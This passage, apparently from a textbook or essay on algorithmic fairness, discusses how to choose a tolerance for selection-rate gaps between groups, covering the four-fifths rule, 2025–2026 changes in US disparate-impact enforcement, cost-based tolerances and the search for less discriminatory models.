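Somebody has to choose a tolerance, such as 0.05, before an auditor can test whether a gap exceeds it. The theory does not help with this choice, since Zeng and colleagues' method finds the most accurate classifier for whatever tolerance δ the user enters.

### Round numbers in research

Researchers often use tolerances of 0.05 or 0.10, as Bell and colleagues do, or try several values to see how the results change, as Zeng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues do. IBM's online demonstration of AIF360 labels a selection gap between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair.

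These numbers are conventions, and none of them rests on evidence that serious harm begins at a gap of 0.10 rather than 0.07 or 0.13. Sharing a convention helps researchers compare their methods, but a lender that calls 0.10 "the accepted limit" has not given a reason for using it.

### The four-fifths rule

One limit has official standing in the United States. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted guidelines on how employers should choose and check hiring tests. Under a rule of thumb in the guidelines, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally don't if it is more. Under the same paragraph, a smaller difference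 can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it involves only a few people.

The four-fifths rule applies to jobs, but we can do the same calculation for the lender. Its ratio is 0.66, well below four-fifths. To reach four-fifths without changing anything in group 1, the lender would have to approve 224 people in group 0 instead of 185, and the remaining gap would be 0.112.

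No single δ reproduces the rule, because the difference it permits is one-fifth of the higher rate.

| Higher selection rate | Lowest permitted rate | Permitted difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 72% | 0.18 |
| 56% | 44.8% | 0.112 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.02 |

A tolerance of 0.10 matches the rule only when the higher rate is 50%. It is stricter than the rule when the higher rate is above 50% and looser when it is below.

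Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for treating the rule as a legal definition of discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find against an employer. Regulators with limited resources use the rule outside court, while judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Judges also have to decide which population to compare, which for firefighters who serve Brooklyn could be the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Even a clear statistical difference does not settle the case, because the employer can still justify its practice.

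The version of the rule common in computer science also changes the calculation. The original rule divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, whereas the version that Watkins and colleagues criticise divides the minority's rate by the majority's. If an employer hires 50% of majority applicants and 80% of minority applicants, the original rule gives the majority a ratio of 0.625, which is evidence of adverse impact on the majority. The computer science version gives 1.6 and raises no concern.

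### American law in December 2026

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that the law also covers the consequences of an employer's practices. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

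A claim now has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The statute sets no numerical threshold for any of these steps.

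In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that employers who can be liable for unequal results alone will make decisions by race to protect themselves. It reads the law as covering only practices that are significantly likely to reflect intentional discrimination, and as requiring an employer to show only that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose.

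The same opinion describes the guidelines as still in effect. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC planned in its regulatory agenda to issue a final rule withdrawing them in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. In October the agency sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, which Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes. The agency appears not to have issued a final rule by early December, so the four-fifths rule seems to have remained in effect. A separate plan to drop the guidelines' record-keeping requirements still had to go through public comment. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

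Lenders are subject to a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Act covers only intentional discrimination, a question the Supreme Court has never decided. On July 21, 2026, a rule from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, took effect and changed the disparate-impact provisions in its credit regulations. In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind. The FTC also agreed to modify some obligations from earlier settlements, including one with Passport Auto Group. A footnote in *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies", along with Fisher's exact test, one of the significance tests that Watkins and colleagues describe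 as reliable.

American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that agencies can stop enforcing a statute but cannot repeal it. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and state agencies can still bring cases. According to Ogletree Deakins, a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools or apply their own disparate-impact standards. Withdrawing the guidelines would remove an official method for proving that a test is job-related, though judges might still rely on its principles. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in housing, which includes home loans.

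The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former leaders of the EEOC called the June opinion on Title VII "legally flawed". One of them, the agency's former chair Charlotte Burrows, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the right question to ask of any screening device, including an AI system, is the one in the 1964 Act: whether the device measures what the job requires. If no one asks that question, an automated system can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain.

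The dispute matters for any tolerance on a racial gap, because correcting the gap can mean treating people differently by race. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did best. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Title VII also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, so an employer generally couldn't apply Zeng and colleagues' group-specific cut-offs to such a test.

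The constitutional objection is strongest against an employer that changes individual decisions based on race to reach a target number, and weaker against a limit that only starts an inquiry. An employer with a ratio of 0.66 can keep its test if the test predicts job performance. The FTC replies that this defence gives little protection in practice, so employers balance their numbers to avoid being sued. It cites judicial opinions and legal commentary, but data on how often employers do this would be better evidence.

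### Four ways to choose a tolerance

An analyst can choose δ from the trade-off curve, perhaps at a bend where accuracy suddenly starts to fall faster. The curve in the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities of repayment has no such bend, so the analyst still has to decide how many mistakes a smaller gap is worth.

Putting a price on both sides makes that decision explicit. The example has 5,000 applicants in each group and an original selection gap of 0.25. Suppose each mistake costs $1,000. At a gap of δ, closing one more percentage point then costs about

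$40,000 × (0.25 − δ)

Narrowing the gap by one percentage point costs almost nothing at first, $6,000 when the gap has fallen to 0.10, and $10,000 near parity. One percentage point amounts to 50 loans in group 0, so a regulator willing to pay $120 per loan for greater equality would pay $6,000 per point and should choose a δ of 0.10. If each mistake costs $2,000, the same regulator should choose a δ of 0.175.

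The size of the tolerance δ depends on who decides how much weight to give errors and the gap between groups. A lender will count its losses from defaults and the profit it misses by refusing good borrowers, but it has little reason to count the harm a refusal does to the applicant. It also gains nothing directly from a smaller gap. If it sets both weights alone, it will tend to choose a large δ.

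A legislature or regulator can instead set one limit for everybody. This makes the limit predictable and prevents lenders from choosing one for their own convenience. But the same limit can add many more mistakes for one lender than for another. A tolerance of 0.10 adds 45 mistakes per 10,000 applicants for the lender in the example and 600 for the lender whose applicants all have either a 90% or a 10% chance of repaying.

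The fourth method reverses the problem. The regulator fixes the loss of accuracy that it will accept, ε, and the lender must find the smallest gap within that allowance:

minimise |gap(f)| subject to R(f) ≤ R* + ε

R(f) is the error rate of classifier f, and R* is the lowest error rate possible with no limit on the gap. In the example, the smallest gap shrinks as ε grows, following 0.25 − √(5ε) until it reaches zero.

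| Extra mistakes allowed per 10,000 | Smallest gap, evenly spread probabilities | Smallest gap, probabilities of 0.9 or 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 125 | 0 | 0.22 |

With a fixed δ, the second lender gives up far more accuracy than the first, while with a fixed ε it keeps a far larger gap. Both methods pick a point on the same curve, so for a single lender whose curve everybody knows, either method can produce any result the other can. They differ when a regulator must write one rule for many lenders. The regulator should fix δ if it mainly wants to prevent large gaps, and ε if it mainly wants to prevent avoidable ones.

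### Less discriminatory algorithms

The last step of the Title VII test resembles the reverse problem with ε set to zero, because the alternative must be equally effective. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) studies how firms and plaintiffs could search for such an alternative when the disputed practice is a predictive model.

They start from model multiplicity, the fact that many models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions about particular people. One of these models may also select two groups at much more similar rates than another does. This is possible because real models fall short of the most accurate rule in different ways.

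Laufer and colleagues first work out which combinations of accuracy and selection gap are possible, given the groups' sizes and base rates. They find that a classifier with a smaller gap exists in most reasonable settings. To see why, suppose the original lender, with 1,500 applicants, keeps its decisions in group 1 and changes those in group 0.

| Group 0 | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Selection rate | Mistakes |
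| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 140 of 200 | 45 of 300 | 0.37 | 105 |
| Alternative | 188 of 200 | 92 of 300 | 0.56 | 104 |

The alternative reaches demographic parity with 304 mistakes, one fewer than the lender makes now. Perfect decisions would leave a gap of 0.20, and each mistake can narrow it by at most 1/500, so parity requires at least 100 mistakes. This minimum would rule out reaching parity with fewer mistakes only for a lender that already made 100 or fewer.

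The table does not show that the lender could build such a classifier. The lender would have to pick out 48 of the 60 repayers it now refuses, while approving only 47 more defaulters. The alternative also opens other gaps. Disparity of opportunity (DO) becomes −0.14 and predictive disparity (PD) becomes −0.11, so repayers and defaulters in group 1 would each have a lower chance of a loan than those in the other group. A lender that compared only selection rates would count this as an improvement.

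Laufer and colleagues prove that the general search for a better model is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. They argue that this is unlikely to stop firms in practice, because a firm doesn't need the least discriminatory model to improve on the one it has. On real datasets, they randomly generated alternative models of the same type, and some had a smaller gap on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance. These results support asking firms to search, but they don't show how much a particular lender could improve.

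Measurements on existing data can make almost any model look better. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly the good borrowers in a lender's old data and everybody in its new data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap between groups on the new data, but no lender could use it. A court therefore has to judge how a proposed model would perform on future applicants. Laufer and colleagues recommend a standard of reasonableness that includes whether the new model is much more complicated than the old one. Simple models are usually less likely to succeed only by fitting quirks of past data.

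Selecting the best of many models creates a similar problem. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true selection gap of 0.19, and measures each on a separate sample of 1,500 applicants. With the standard error of 0.027 calculated earlier, the smallest measured gap would typically be about 0.12. Measuring every model on the same sample would reduce this effect, because the models would share some of the noise, but would not remove it. The lender should therefore test the chosen model on applicants whose data were not used to choose it. Laufer and colleagues cite a warning by Black and others about "D-hacking", in which a firm reports improvements in fairness that do not carry over to new data.

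The requirement of equal accuracy also needs a tolerance. If two models are equally accurate but disagree about 10% of 1,500 applicants, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about ±0.016, so this sample can't prove that the two are exactly equal. A court that demanded such proof would reject every alternative model, just as an auditor who demanded proof of exact parity would fail every lender.

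People also disagree about who should search for a fairer alternative. Black and others argue that the firm should, because it can easily develop many models. The Office of Legal Counsel puts the burden on the claimant, who must show that the alternative works as well and costs no more. If either point is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. A rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the means to train another model, so under this reading many avoidable gaps would probably go unchallenged.

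### The moral case against a tolerance

Critics can point out that a tolerance becomes a target. A lender that wants the highest accuracy and has to keep the gap within 0.10 will aim for 0.10 or slightly less, even if it could halve the gap with little loss of accuracy.

A tolerance can also allow a gap that does not improve accuracy, even though the usual defence of a tolerance is that equality reduces accuracy. Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models, one with a selection gap of 0.09 and the other with a gap of 0.02. Both gaps are within a tolerance of 0.10, so the lender may choose the first model just because it was ready a week earlier. If the selection rate in group 1 is the same under both models and group 0 has 5,000 applicants, that choice denies loans to 350 more applicants in group 0.

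Small permitted gaps can compound over several stages. If each of four hiring stages passes 50% of the candidates from group 1 and 45% of those from group 0, every stage has a gap of 0.05 and a ratio of 0.90. The employer ends up hiring 6.25% of group 1 and 4.1% of group 0, a ratio of 0.66. The overall gap is 0.02, so a tolerance of 0.05 would not flag the disparity at any stage or overall. The four-fifths rule would flag it if the employer applied the rule to the whole process, as the 1978 guidelines normally require.

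A duty to keep reducing the gap would address the first two complaints. Radiation safety rules combine a maximum dose with a duty to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Under a similar rule, a lender would have to keep its gap below δ and also choose the smallest gap it could reach within an accuracy loss of ε. The lender with two equally accurate models would then have to use the one with a gap of 0.02. Someone still has to choose ε, and a lender could argue that even a tiny loss is unacceptable. But ε would be easier to defend than δ alone, because it specifies how much accuracy the lender should give up for equality.

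Another objection is that a limit on the absolute gap treats both directions alike. Someone who believes that lenders have long shut group 0 out of credit may see a gap of +0.05 as continuing that injustice and a gap of −0.05 as modestly repairing it. They could propose a one-sided limit or an uneven range.

Others object that an applicant refused in group 1 may have had no part in the earlier injustice and loses just as much from the refusal. A limit that differs by race or sex would also face a serious obstacle in American employment law. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups equally. The case concerned deliberate discrimination, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that its reasoning also applies to disparate impact. Some legal scholars have argued instead that white men cannot bring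 disparate-impact claims. A hospital that wants to find more missed cancers in a neglected group has a stronger moral case for a one-sided limit, because it can improve screening for that group without taking care away from anyone else.

An institution can publish its reasons for whatever limit it chooses. A lender that says only "δ = 0.10" gives applicants nothing to dispute. It could instead report how many more mistakes it would make at parity than at 0.10, name the models it tried, and explain why it considers the remaining gap acceptable. A critic could then argue that the lender had overestimated the cost of defaults or ignored a better model. The lender would also have to repeat the calculation when its data improve, because closing the gap may then add far fewer mistakes than it did before.
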